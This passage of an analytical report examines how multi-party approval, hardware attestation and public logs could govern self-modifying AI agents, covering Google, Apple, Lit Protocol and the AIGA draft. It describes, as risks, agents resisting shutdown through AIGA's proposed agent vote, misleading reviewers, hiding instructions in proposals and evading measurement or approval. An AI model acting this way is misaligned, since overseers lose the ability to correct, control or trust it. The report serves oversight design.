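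Users still have to place a lot of trust in Apple. In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits praised the use of secure boot but warned that attestation gives users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. For the original servers, Apple designed the chips, certified their keys and signed the software. It also wrote the program on the phone that checks all of this.

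On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips with Google's Titan security chip. Attestation now depends on at least two independent hardware vendors for any component that could leak users' data if an attacker took it over. This applies the principle of multi-signature approval to hardware, since a stolen key from one manufacturer should not be enough to fake a report. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the Google machines in the fleet. It said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview, with an updated security guide later in the year.

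Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) also reports that, after the expansion, Apple's devices still trust only software that Apple has approved, wherever it runs.

Outside inspection has found at least one serious flaw. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Apple paid the researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding a flaw that could expose data connected with users' requests. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, the public record of what appears to be the same flaw, lists every release before the repaired one as affected. Such records often include all earlier versions by default, so the list does not establish how long the flaw existed. While it did, affected servers would have produced valid attestations that matched the log, and phones would have accepted them.

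### Who counts as the second person

Google's BAB makes it hard for one employee to deploy harmful code without a colleague's help, but users have to trust Google to enforce this. Apple's PCC makes it hard for Apple itself to run secret software on users' data, regardless of how many employees approved the release. An agent that writes its own next version creates a problem for both systems.

Google's rule requires an engineer other than the author to review a change, and the 2024 document does not discuss AI models as authors or reviewers. If an engineer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it, this seems to satisfy the rule, because the agent is the author and the engineer is the reviewer. But the same person has requested and approved the change, which is the kind of action by one person that BAB exists to prevent. To keep the original protection, Google would have to count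 whoever directs the agent as an author and require a different engineer to review the change.

If the agent decides on a change itself and another model reviews it, no person has seen the code. Two accounts running the same model can produce two valid signatures, but both have that model's blind spots. Even different models may share more blind spots than two people would. The agent must also have no control over the reviewer's model or instructions. BAB's rule that policy changes need review would help here only if a person does the review.

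A human colleague is also harder to practise on than a model. An attacker who knows which model reviews the code can run a copy privately and adjust a harmful change until the copy accepts it. If an engineer kept showing a colleague slightly different versions of a back door, the colleague would soon ask for an explanation. The colleague could also lose their job for approving it, which gives them a reason to be careful that a model does not have.

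Google acknowledges that human review before deployment does not suit a few kinds of work, including the iterative development of machine-learning code. It says it uses other controls in those cases but does not describe them. An agent's revising itself several times a day looks more like iterative machine-learning development than ordinary software development. If Google treated it that way, the agent's safety would depend on controls that outsiders cannot assess.

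One option is to require signatures from reviewers that do different jobs. In an example policy from Lees and Chuvakin, a program must come from the central build system, pass a vulnerability scanner and be approved by quality-assurance engineers. An attacker who takes over the scanner still has to get past the other two checks. Models could scan and test an agent's new version, while a person decides whether it should have any new powers.

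### Whether detection comes soon enough

An agent's new version would go through Apple's log like any other release. Apple would decide whether to sign it, phones would accept it once it was in the log, and outsiders could examine it afterwards.

Researchers might have to wait to inspect a release. Phones won't use a release until its measurement is in the log, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software, or until relevant updates are available if that is sooner. Until then, researchers may have only a hash, which shows that a release exists but not what it does. At its past pace, Hope, the Ouroboros agent, would commit about 600 changes to itself in 90 days, so under the same rule researchers could receive a version that was hundreds of changes out of date. They would then need time to find any problems in it.

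Whether this is soon enough depends on the harm. If a release collected slightly more data than it should, finding out after two months would still let Apple stop it and limit the damage. If an agent's new version sent private messages to a stranger or emptied a bank account, the harm could be done in minutes, and the log would mainly help investigators identify the version responsible.

Public logs also give a company a strong reason not to hide a back door in its software, because it knows researchers will eventually read the software and it would lose customers if they found one. This deterrent works less well for an agent, because its operator may fear embarrassment but the agent might not. It also can't prevent mistakes that neither of them has noticed.

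A log could prevent harm if software were published before it was used. Apple could publish the complete software and have phones refuse it for a week, which would be a form of timelock. Researchers could then warn of problems before anyone sent it data. They would still depend on Apple to act, unless it gave them a vote, as some blockchain networks do with new software. A delay would also hold back urgent repairs, and publishing a repair in advance would show attackers the vulnerability. An operator could allow faster release for versions that only remove powers or restore approved code, if someone other than the agent decided which versions qualified.

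A company can use internal review and a public log together. According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), Google has published a tamper-proof record of the server software for Private AI Compute, its service for processing sensitive data with AI, along with the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to check the software before sending personal data. A second engineer could approve the code for an agent's new version before release, and a public log could let outsiders look for problems that engineer missed.

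Google also plans to let Private AI Compute keep users' information between sessions, in encrypted storage that only their own devices can unlock. This should protect their privacy, but as with Hope's unmeasured memory files, a hostile instruction stored there would not show up in the public record. The encryption would also stop researchers from searching the memory for it.

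## Lit Protocol's rule that keys go only to approved versions

Google relies on a second reviewer, and Apple on attested servers and a public list. Lit Protocol, a company that manages cryptographic keys for software developers, combines a vote, attestation and a public record. New software on its servers gets no keys until at least two of four key holders have approved its exact contents. This resembles the earlier example of versions A and B, except that Lit's developers write the new versions.

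Most of the public information about the system comes from the company. Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* sets out the voting rules, including the number of approvers and the threshold, and gives commands anyone can use to check them on the public blockchain where the votes take place. Checking is worthwhile because an early version of the page named the wrong owner for one part of the system, an error the company has since corrected.

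### What Lit's service does

Lit Protocol's *Lit V3 Is Live* describes the current service, Chipotle. Developers use it to sign transactions and decrypt data without having to store private keys. A TEE holds a root key and derives other keys from it as needed. Developers write small programs, called Lit Actions, that run inside the TEE and use those keys under set conditions. For example, an action might decrypt a file only for someone who owns a particular digital token.

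Smart contracts on Base, a public blockchain, contain the rules on who may use which key. A smart contract is a program that every computer in a blockchain network runs, so no single computer can change the result.

Lit's earlier network split each key among several machines, which had to cooperate on every signature. Lit Protocol replaced it with a service that handles each request in a single TEE, which is faster and cheaper. It promotes the service to people building AI agents because an agent can use it with an ordinary web request. But an attacker who defeats the hardware of one machine might now reach keys that used to require break-ins at several, so forged attestation is a more serious threat. Several parties must still approve changes to the software, but no longer each use of a key.

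### The compose hash

Lit's service is built on dstack, open-source software from Phala Network. It runs containers inside a virtual machine isolated by Intel's TDX, a counterpart to the AMD technology described earlier. zkSecurity (2025), a firm that audited parts of dstack, explains how dstack identifies the software it runs.

A configuration file lists the containers and how to start them. Phala calls the SHA-256 hash of this file the compose hash. According to Lit Protocol's *Chain of Trust Reference*, Lit's file names every container by the hash of its contents. A label such as "latest" could later point to different software without any change to the file. Because the file uses fixed hashes instead, approving the 32-byte compose hash approves an exact set of programs.

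The Intel hardware keeps measurement registers that software can add to but not reset. Some cover the firmware, the kernel and the start-up settings. The operating system then records the compose hash in another register, RTMR3, before it requests any keys. Each new event extends a chain of SHA-384 hashes, as each page of memory does in AMD's design. The register starts as 48 zero bytes, so a verifier with the list of events can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the value the hardware signed.

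The compose hash does not cover everything that could affect an agent. According to zkSecurity, the compose file lists the names of environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) but not their values, and optional user settings are in a separate file. The events that dstack records before requesting keys include neither the values nor the user settings. Prompts kept in either place would therefore not be subject to the vote, nor would memories on the application's encrypted disk.

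Two consultants did the audit between 26 May and 13 June 2025. They reported, among other things, that the firmware build trusted the host's virtual machine manager, which is supposed to be untrusted. Phala addressed the findings in a later release. The audit's listed scope included the guest software and the operating-system image but not the key service or the smart contracts, which enforce the vote.

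### How a release gets its keys

A new version of Chipotle goes through these steps:

1. A developer's change passes code review and enters the main branch of Lit's repository.
2. GitHub's build service turns the source into containers and signs them. The signatures go into Rekor, a public transparency log.
3. Lit's software calculates the compose hash and proposes adding it to the approved list in a smart contract.
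4. Approvers examine the proposal. When two of the four have signed, someone executes the transaction and the hash joins the list.
5. Lit deploys the new version. The virtual machine starts, records its compose hash and obtains a report signed by the Intel hardware.
6. The key service checks the report against Intel's certificates. It then reads the blockchain to confirm that the operating system, the key service's own version, the compose hash and the physical machine are all on approved lists.
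7. If every check passes, the key service releases the keys.

If Lit deploys a version without a vote, the machine starts but gets no keys, so it cannot serve customers. This could cause an outage if Lit had already stopped the old version. Phala's *Multisig and Governance* describes a deployment process that avoids this by leaving the old version running until the new version's hash is on the approved list.

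If the vote passes but nobody deploys the version, nothing changes for customers. However, the hash stays on the list, and anyone with permission to deploy can use it later without another vote. An agent with that permission could collect approvals for several versions and deploy one months later, when the approvers no longer remember it. Phala calls leftover entries harmless because they are never used, but that depends on who can deploy software.

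Outsiders can use the record of this process to see when each hash was added to the list and which blockchain addresses approved it, but they can't tell whether four different people control those addresses or what each person read before signing.

### What the approvers check

Lit Protocol asks each approver to check that the signature on the containers shows GitHub built them from a reviewed change in the right repository. The approver should also recalculate the compose hash, confirm that it matches the one in the proposal, and review the differences between the current release and the new one.

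An approver can easily recalculate the compose hash, which catches a proposal with the wrong hash. But the calculation starts from a configuration file that already contains the containers' hashes, so it doesn't show that the containers were built from the source code. The approver relies on GitHub's build service for that, much as Google relies on its own build system. An attacker who took over the service could add a back door that passes all three checks, and only a reproducible build of the containers would reveal it.

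Phala warns that Safe's transaction tool, which many teams use to collect signatures, does not verify that a compose hash refers to anything meaningful. An approver whose screen shows a false proposal, as happened in the Bybit theft, can sign the wrong hash even if their key is secure.

### Who can change the lists

Upgrade Governance describes all four keys as Lit-controlled, and Lit also runs the deployment, so the company can approve and install any code if two of its key holders agree. Lit's claim that no single party can push code to its production machines is therefore true of an employee who holds one key, but not of the company. In this respect the rule is more like Google's second reviewer than a vote among independent organisations.

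Lit does not control all the lists. According to its current documentation, a separate group at Phala owns the contract that lists the approved operating systems and key-service versions, and two of that group's three approvers can make a change. In the early version of the documentation, the owner was Lit's own group.

An attacker may need to corrupt only one of the two groups, Lit's or Phala's, even though a new machine needs approval on both companies' lists. With two of Lit's keys, the attacker can approve a malicious application and run it on the existing operating system. Two of Phala's keys are enough to approve a malicious operating system, which could report the compose hash of an approved Lit release while running something else, because the operating system records that hash. The attacker would still need a machine on Lit's approved list, but a corrupt insider at Phala might be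 able to provide one, because Phala operates the cloud service.

Customers who don't want to depend on Lit's votes can run their own copy of Chipotle, choose their own approvers and decide when to adopt each release. They still have to decide who controls the operating system and the key service.

### How many approvers to require

Suppose that over some period each approver's key has a 5% chance of falling into an attacker's hands, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker gets at least M of the N keys is the sum, for every k from M to N, of

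C(N, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys from N. For Lit's rule, this gives 6 × 0.05² × 0.95² + 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴, or about 1.4%.

If each approver has a 10% chance of being unreachable, a similar calculation gives the chance that fewer than M can sign, which would stall the vote. The last column of the table adds a 1% chance of an event that compromises all the approvers at once, such as malicious code in the signing software they share. These probabilities are only illustrations, but they can be used to compare rules.

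| Rule | Attacker gets enough keys | Vote stalls | Attack risk with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 2-of-4 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 3-of-4 | 0.05% | 5.2% | 1.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 4-of-6 | 0.01% | 1.6% | 1.01% |

Lit's 2-of-4 rule is the least likely to stall and the easiest to attack. Adding a fourth approver to a 2-of-3 group makes it easier to find two people who can sign, but gives an attacker another key to steal. Raising Lit's threshold to three would cut the risk from independent thefts to about 0.05%, but more than 5% of votes would stall. A 3-of-5 rule gives most of that protection with far fewer stalled votes.

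If Lit's and Phala's groups are independent and an attacker can succeed through either, the chance that at least one group loses enough keys is 1 − (1 − 0.0140) × (1 − 0.00725), or about 2.1%. A stricter rule for Lit alone would leave the 0.7% risk from Phala's 2-of-3 group.

The shared cause matters much more once the threshold is reasonably high. In the 3-of-5 case, the combined risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1%, and the shared cause accounts for about 90% of it. Halving each key's chance of theft would reduce the total only to about 1.0%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to about 0.6%. Lit would therefore probably gain more from having approvers who use different devices, work for different employers and examine releases in different ways than from adding a sixth approver who uses the same software.

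Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends five to seven approvers from at least two organisations for production systems, with a threshold of at least two-thirds. Lit has four approvers from one organisation and a threshold of half. Phala's own 2-of-3 group meets the two-thirds threshold but has fewer members than Phala recommends.

### Delaying an approved release

Lit's votes take effect as soon as someone executes the transaction. Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025) warns that such an arrangement leaves a security team no time to respond after the last signature. An attacker with two of Lit's keys and access to its deployment system could approve a malicious release and start it within minutes.

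A timelock would hold the approved transaction in a public queue before it could run. Phala recommends a delay of 24 to 72 hours in production. During that time, an approver could notice an unexpected vote, or a customer could move assets away from keys held by Lit. For the delay to stop an attack rather than only give warning of it, someone has to watch the queue, and a person outside the compromised group needs the power to cancel the transaction.

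But the delay can also slow the response to an attack. In the process Phala describes, the timelock applies to removing a hash as well as adding one, and nobody can bypass it, even in an emergency. If Lit adopted a 48-hour delay in this form and then found a serious flaw in an approved version, that version could still receive keys for two days after the vote to remove it.

It would make more sense to delay the addition of hashes but allow their removal at once. An attacker who could remove hashes might cause an outage, but could not give keys to new software. Phala lets customers choose the contract that owns an application's list, so an operator could write one that delays only additions.

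Even a good timelock would significantly restrict an agent. Hope, the Ouroboros agent described earlier, averaged nearly seven self-modification commits a day. At that rate, a 48-hour wait would leave the version in use about 13 commits behind the one being written. Exempting small changes would bring back the problem of deciding which changes count as small.

### Returning to an old version

Lit keeps old releases on the list when it approves a new one. If the new version fails, Lit can deploy the previous one immediately, without another vote.

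As with the old entry a1 in the earlier example, this also helps an attacker, who could use the deployment system to restart a flawed release without stealing any approver's key. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* argues that even an attacker who took over Phala's cloud system could not make the key service accept an unapproved hash, but that protection does not apply to an old hash still on the list.

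The problem grows with the number of releases. If each version has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw that someone discovers later, a list of 50 versions has a 64% chance of including at least one. Lit can remove a dangerous version with another 2-of-4 vote, but only if somebody knows about the flaw and remembers that the old hash is still valid.

Approvers could keep only the current and previous versions approved. Safe's tool can combine several actions in one transaction, so the vote to add a release could also remove an older one. This would allow a quick rollback after a failed update without giving an attacker dozens of old versions to choose from.

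A running copy of the software can keep using its keys after a vote removes its hash from the list. The key service checks the list when a machine starts, and zkSecurity reports that dstack saves the released keys in a file inside the virtual machine. Lit would have to stop that copy and, if somebody had extracted the keys, replace them too.

### Requiring permission to continue

Weight Custody Manifests (WCM), a draft specification for protecting AI models, deals with this by making permission expire. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published on 23 September 2026, describes how a company could run a confidential model on its own machines without being able to copy the weights, the numbers a model learns during training.

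The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the serving programs allowed to use them. The model's builder and the custodian that runs the key service both sign the policy. When a serving program requests the key, the service sends a fresh challenge and checks the attestation report, including evidence from the graphics chip if the policy requires it. The service encrypts its reply to a public key in the report, as AWS's key service does.

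NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar process in which the model provider encrypts the model and writes the release policy, while another organisation operates the machine. In both designs, the machine's operator does not decide alone which software may read the weights. Lit's approvers and deployment team, by comparison, work for the same company.

After receiving the key, a serving program under WCM must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving and erase the key. With a one-hour interval, a withdrawn version should lose access within about an hour, even if nobody can reach the machine to shut it down. A shorter interval limits the damage from a bad version but makes an outage at the authorisation service more disruptive.

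The serving program must erase the key itself. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that changing a status in the Python code does not prove that the key is gone from the machine's memory. The program also needs a trustworthy clock, or its operator could turn back the time and keep using an expired permission. The builder must still review the approved program for any function that exports the weights.

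The published demonstration shows only that the policy check works. The check accepts an approved measurement and rejects a changed one, but the demonstration uses artificial attestation evidence and a placeholder key, with no model or hardware enclave. The software also passed 91 of its own conformance tests, which are not an independent certification and do not cover the cryptographic check of graphics-chip evidence.

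WCM could prevent a self-modifying agent from moving a confidential model to unapproved serving software. It would not, by itself, prevent the agent from rewriting its harness, because the harness is a separate program that sends requests to the model. The operator would also need to measure the harness and have the serving program accept requests only from approved versions.

### When the agent proposes the release

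In Lit's process, software already makes the formal proposal after a developer's change passes review. Phala explains how a team can automate this further with a bot that creates a pending vote whenever someone prepares an update. An agent could use the same tools to write a new version, build it and ask for approval without human help. The key service would check the new version's compose hash the same way it checks a developer's.

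The approvers' job would be harder because an agent's explanation of a change might be wrong or deliberately misleading, whereas developers can explain why they made a change and answer questions about it. Approvers should therefore compare the new source with the last approved version themselves instead of relying on the agent's summary. They also need to inspect changes to the build instructions, because an agent that can edit those could produce a harmful container from harmless-looking application code.

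The agent should not have permission to deploy software freely. Under Lit's current rule, an agent with that permission could return to any version still on the approved list, including one with weaker limits on its behaviour. It could also start an approved version that its operators had decided not to use. Keeping deployment under separate control and removing old hashes from the list would prevent this but would slow repairs.

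Lit's 2-of-4 voting rule governs the software that runs Lit's service, not the agents that use it. An agent on another computer could therefore rewrite itself and keep sending requests with the same access credentials. Lit Protocol offers an option in which an approved program inside the enclave uses a password or other credential on the agent's behalf. The agent never receives that credential, so it cannot pass it to its next version. It could still misuse the permitted functions.

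An agent written as a Lit Action would face a stricter check. Lit identifies each action by a hash of its code, so an edited action has a new identity. Owners can restrict a wallet to particular actions and require several signatures to change those permissions. An edited agent then could not use the wallet until the owners approved the new version. But Lit also lets owners give an access key permission to use all their wallets, which would be much too broad for an agent that could use the key to submit new actions.

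The operator could instead run the whole agent in its own dstack machine, with a list of approved versions and a separate group of approvers. Each new container would then need a vote before it could get keys. But many agents change themselves without building a new container, by editing a script or downloading a tool while they run. In dstack, the compose hash would stay the same after such a change, and the agent would still have the keys from its last start. An application can record extra events in RTMR3 while it runs, but an agent could avoid a vote by leaving out its own edits.

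For the rule to cover such an agent, the measured operating system would have to prevent it from running any code outside the approved containers. This would be reasonable for a fixed service such as Lit's, whose developers can release a new version when they need one. But a coding agent often has to write and run small programs to do its job. It could run them in a test environment like the one suggested for Hope, without access to sealed keys. The operator could then require a vote before any of that code became part of the agent.

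## The AIGA draft protocol for approving an agent's changes to itself

*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) proposes a procedure for approving an agent's changes to itself. The agent submits a proposal, and five AI reviewers classify it by risk. Low-risk changes pass automatically, and human approvers decide on the rest.

AIGA is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and not a standard. Edward Aylward submitted it as an individual on 26 January 2026, and no IETF working group had adopted it by early July. It was due to expire on 30 July, and Aylward does not appear to have published a later version. The draft reports no implementation or tests.

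The AIGA draft has had a little attention within the IETF. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), a working-group draft on adding attestation to encrypted connections, cites AIGA's risk tiers as one use for attesting a machine while it runs. An earlier version of Mihalcea's draft was the only entry in a May 2026 copy of the IETF's *References to draft-aylward-aiga-2*. Muhammad Usama Sardar, an engineer who reviewed AIGA, also worked on Mihalcea's draft, so the citation is weak evidence of wider interest.

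### A supervising program beneath the agent

An AIGA agent has two layers. The upper layer is untrusted and contains the AI model and the code that directs it. The lower layer is the "kernel", which here means a supervising program, not the core of an operating system. The kernel is the trusted computing base, and the agent cannot modify it.

The kernel intercepts the agent's attempts to run code, use the network, change files, start processes, perform cryptographic operations or claim computing resources. If a stored policy covers the operation, the kernel allows it. Otherwise it asks the Authority, a regional body that registers agents and rules on their requests. The Authority can allow the operation, refuse it or pass it to a human. The kernel enforces the decision and logs it. It can also shut the agent down.

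Aylward assumes that some agents will try to escape oversight, so his check, unlike the review code in Ouroboros, is placed where they cannot edit it.

AIGA's hardware checks mostly cover the kernel. In the earlier example, version B lost its key because its hash was new. An ordinary AIGA hardware report would not show such a change, because it contains the hash of the kernel's code, which stays the same when the agent running above it changes. The scheme therefore depends on the kernel detecting self-modifications. This is fairly easy when the agent replaces a program file, but much harder when it adds an instruction to its memory, since it may write to its memory hundreds of times a day. A stored policy that lets the agent write to a folder would also let it change any code or prompts kept there.

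The kernel should rarely change, so its approved hash can stay in place for months while the agent learns and edits its notes.

Aylward (2026) tried the opposite approach in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture (AIGA)*, a separate draft with the same acronym published 13 days earlier. It puts the hash of the agent's core binary into the agent's certificate. Agents in the two highest risk classes must send a hardware-signed report every 60 seconds showing that the running binary still matches the hash. An agent that replaced its binary would fail this check within about a minute. However, Mihalcea points out that an agent's tools, prompts and choice of model can all change without any change to the binary.

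### Five tiers of risk

Aylward argues that oversight should be proportional to risk, so that not every chatbot needs special hardware. He also argues that it should be cheap enough for operators to accept, because agents outside the scheme would otherwise cost less to run. The Authority assigns each agent to a tier based on factors including the harm it could do, its autonomy and whether it can modify itself. Aylward describes the values below as illustrative and adjustable. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

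| Tier | Examples | Protection for the kernel | Check-in | Time allowed offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Chatbots, filters | Software attestation | Every 24 hours | Unlimited |
| T1 | Coding assistants | Software attestation and an audit | Every hour | Unlimited |
| T2 | Trading bots, vehicles | Certified hardware or a TEE | Every 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| T3 | Critical infrastructure, AGI | Several TEEs and a hardware key store | Continuous | 5 minutes |
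| T4 | Weapons, export-controlled AGI | No network connection, control by several parties | Real time | None |

The lowest tiers, T0 and T1, have a serious weakness. The Authority sends a nonce, and the kernel combines it with its own code in a keyed hash. No separate layer checks which code is running, so a modified kernel could pass by calculating the hash from a saved copy of the old code. Elsewhere the draft requires every kernel to run in a TEE or equivalent certified hardware, which would prevent this but would also remove the saving that the lower tiers are meant to provide.

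A self-modifying agent could well start in T1, because coding assistants belong there and T1 agents may change their own code with the Authority's permission. Aylward requires recertification when an agent becomes more capable, but the agent itself reports changes in its capabilities. Random checks and periodic recertification might catch an agent that understates these changes. It would be safer to place any agent that can modify itself in T2 or above, whatever its job.

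The rules for T4, the top tier, contradict each other because T4 agents run without a network connection but must check in with the Authority in real time. A dedicated line might reconcile these rules, but the draft does not mention one.

### The liveness token

When an agent checks in successfully, the Authority gives it a liveness token, a short-lived signed statement that the agent is in an acceptable state. The token identifies the agent's public key and installation, and has an expiry time. Services that deal with the agent must check the token and should stop trusting the agent at its tier once the token expires.

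Aylward requires regular check-ins to limit how long an attacker could control a running agent and to let the Authority withdraw trust when somebody discovers a flaw. Mihalcea agrees that frequent attestation can help but warns that it still leaves a gap between check-ins. If a token lasts until the next check-in, a T1 agent that replaces its kernel just after checking in could keep a valid token for almost an hour.

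The gap may be wider than that, because the draft is unclear about what an agent sends at each check-in. The general description requires fresh attestation evidence, but the message format lists only an "integrity status", an audit summary and routine session data, with no hardware report or nonce. If the kernel reports its own integrity status, a compromised kernel could keep reporting that it is intact.

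T0 and T1 agents can also work offline indefinitely and upload their logs later. This suits a program on a laptop with no connection, but an agent that could block only its traffic to the Authority would also count as offline while still reaching the rest of the internet. Elsewhere, the draft lists an unreachable Authority as a reason for the kernel to shut the agent down, and it does not specify which rule takes priority.

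Tying attestation to important actions would be more reliable. In Mihalcea's draft, agents must present fresh evidence of their permissions and settings before making a payment or running a privileged command. An agent that changed between check-ins would fail the check at its next payment.

### Attestation by two TEEs

At least two different TEEs must protect the environment where T3 and T4 agents run their kernel and AI model. Aylward's example is one in the main processor and another in a security chip. Each produces a signed report, and the Authority must verify both. Aylward reasons that an attacker would need unknown flaws in several kinds of hardware at once, but this helps only if no single attack can defeat both TEEs.

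Two signatures are also less independent if one chip relies on the other for its measurements. A security chip is too small to run a large language model, so it would probably record measurements sent by software on the main processor. If an attacker controls that software from the start, the security chip could sign a false measurement even if the chip itself has no flaw. Designers would have to ensure that each TEE obtains its measurement separately.

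Aylward introduced the rule mainly to stop what he calls a shadow process attack, in which an agent does some of its thinking outside the monitored environment. Two genuine reports show that the approved kernel is running on this machine, but they do not show whether a second copy of the agent is running on a rented server. The kernel's control over network traffic would be a better defence, because it could stop the agent from setting up that copy or sending it work.

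Aylward also expects attestation to prove too much about the agent's reasoning. T3 and T4 agents must sometimes produce an "explainable state report", and he treats the hardware signatures as proof that this report accurately describes how the agent reached its decisions. The signatures can show which software produced the report, but not whether the model's explanation of itself is true, so an approver who relied on it could be misled.

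### How an agent gets a change approved

Aylward calls self-modification the highest-risk operation. An agent must pass adversarial tests before it may modify itself at all. Each change then takes this path:

1. The agent submits a proposal containing the type of update, a justification, a hash of the code changes, any changes in its capabilities and its test results.
2. Five AI reviewers analyse the proposal in parallel. Aylward calls them the Warden Triumvirate, although a triumvirate has three members. They must be diverse and run in sandboxes.
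3. If enough of them, for example three of the five, rate the change as low-risk, the Authority approves it automatically and issues a modification token.
4. If any reviewer rates it as high-risk, or the reviewers disagree, the proposal goes to a Human Review Board. The Authority issues the token only after enough members, for example three of five, have signed.
5. The update goes out in stages with extra monitoring. These include a trial on a few agents, a "shadow mode" and a gradual rollout. In shadow mode, a new version typically runs beside the old one without its decisions taking effect.
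6. If something goes wrong, the Authority can order the agent back to an earlier version known to be good.

Replacing the agent's core AI model always requires human review and recertification. This requirement would address Razzhigaev and colleagues' concern about agents switching to a less restricted model.

The AI reviewers are meant to prevent "governance fatigue", in which an agent sends so many requests that tired humans let a harmful one through. Hope's 9.5 attempts a day suggest this is a real concern. Aylward also expects the reviewers to notice when small approved changes add up to a way around the rules. But each proposal describes only the latest change. To see the total effect, reviewers would need to compare the new version with a fixed earlier one, as Lonkar's audit method does.

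### When the reviewers disagree

Steps 3 and 4 conflict when three or four of the five reviewers rate a change as low-risk and the rest rate it as high-risk. Three votes are enough for automatic approval, but a single high-risk rating is enough to send the change to humans.

The choice between these rules matters a great deal. Suppose each reviewer misjudges one change in ten, whether it is harmful or harmless, and the reviewers err independently:

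| Rule | Harmful change approved automatically | Harmless change sent to humans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three low-risk ratings are enough | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| One high-risk rating sends it to humans | 0.001% | 41% |

If all of Hope's attempts were harmless, its human approvers would receive about one every 12 days under the first rule and nearly four a day under the second. If three people each spent 30 minutes on every attempt, the second rule would take almost six person-hours a day. The second rule is much safer, but it brings back a good part of the workload that the AI reviewers are meant to remove.

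The first rule looks worse when an agent can try repeatedly, and the draft sets no limit on how often an agent may submit a proposal. If reviews were independent, an agent that tried 100 versions of a harmful change would have a 58% chance of getting at least one approved automatically, against about 0.1% under the second rule. At Hope's pace, 100 attempts would take less than 11 days.

The two steps are compatible if some reviewers are allowed not to answer. Three low-risk ratings would then suffice as long as nobody objected. This would keep the system working when two reviewers were unavailable, but an attacker might try to overload the two reviewers most likely to object. A missing answer should therefore count as disagreement, at least for changes to an agent's permissions.

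AI reviewers may also share blind spots. If 1% of harmful changes fooled all five reviewers at once, the risk of approving a harmful change under the stricter rule would rise from 0.001% to about 1%. Aylward asks for diverse reviewers but does not say what counts as diverse, such as models from different companies. An agent could also hide instructions to the reviewers in its written justification. A sandbox would limit what a deceived reviewer could do, but the reviewer's vote would still count.

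### What the token authorises

The proposal message contains a hash of the code changes but has no field for the code itself. Unless the Authority gets the code some other way, reviewers have to rely on the agent's justification and test results. The draft also doesn't require anyone to rebuild the new version from source or repeat the tests.

The hash covers the changes, not the finished program. The same edit can have different effects on different starting versions, just as the effect of deleting line 40 of a document depends on what that line contains. Lit's approvers avoid this by approving the exact contents of a complete release.

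The draft hardly defines the modification token. Aylward lists what a liveness token must contain, but not what a modification token must contain. The section on message formats doesn't mention modification tokens and instead provides for an "authorization token", which may contain the human approvers' signatures and could be the same thing under another name. A safe token would need to name the agent, its current version and the exact new version. It would also need to work only once and expire soon. Without those limits, an agent might reuse an approval for a different change or save it for months.

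A T3 agent that wants to modify its code must wait for an answer from the Authority, a wait the tier table lists as 100 milliseconds. No human board can decide that quickly. A token could at least let the board finish its review beforehand, even if that took days. The kernel would then only have to check the token, which could take milliseconds.

In AIGA, the Authority counts the human signatures and then issues the token. If the token does not have to contain the signatures, the kernel cannot confirm that three people approved the change, and someone who took over the Authority could issue tokens alone. Aylward partly addresses this by requiring at least two regional Authorities to agree on high-risk approvals. It would be safer for the kernel to hold the approvers' public keys and check three signatures itself.

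### Updates to the kernel

The draft forbids kernel changes in every tier, but it also lists kernel updates as a class of update. Perhaps Aylward means that the agent can never change the kernel, but the operator or the Authority can. He does not describe a separate procedure for kernel updates.

Some procedure for updating the kernel is necessary because otherwise its security flaws could never be fixed. But the kernel enforces every other restriction, so anyone who can replace it can remove them all. At the very least, kernel updates should skip the AI reviewers and always go to humans, with more signatures than an ordinary change. An agent should not be able to propose a kernel update, since the proposal could reach the approvers among many routine requests. The November version of *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2025) contains the same contradiction, and it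 remains in the January revision, which added details about keys and liveness tokens.

### A vote against the Authority

The draft lets agents overrule the Authority. If a group of T3 or T4 agents receives a validly signed command that seems abnormal under their internal policy, they can vote on it, even if it is a shutdown command. If more than about 75% vote against it, the whole group ignores the command, enters a restricted mode and alerts the Human Review Board.

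Aylward's reason is that someone might take over the Authority and misuse it, for example by shutting down the agents that run a hospital. But he also counts an Authority that is "legally compelled" to act as compromised, so the agents might resist a court order too.

Restricted mode reduces the danger, but agents in this mode keep running even when the Authority has ordered them to stop. The draft defines the mode in two ways. Under one definition, agents can only communicate with the Authority and wait for instructions, which is close to being shut down. The other also lets them continue operations already approved as safe.

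The vote is a poor safeguard against the agents themselves. Agents in one group probably run the same model and receive the same updates, so a bad update could affect every voter. To prevent collusion, Aylward has each agent sign its vote with a protected key. This stops an outsider from inventing extra voters, but agents with genuine keys can still agree to resist. The draft also does not specify whether the fixed kernel or the changeable agent above it decides that a command is abnormal.

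AIGA already has a better protection against a rogue Authority. Shutting down a whole fleet requires signatures from several regions, so one compromised office cannot do it alone. If that seemed too weak for a hospital, the operator could also require a signature from the hospital's staff. People would then decide whether the shutdown was legitimate, and the agents would have no vote on whether to obey.

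### Agents that never join

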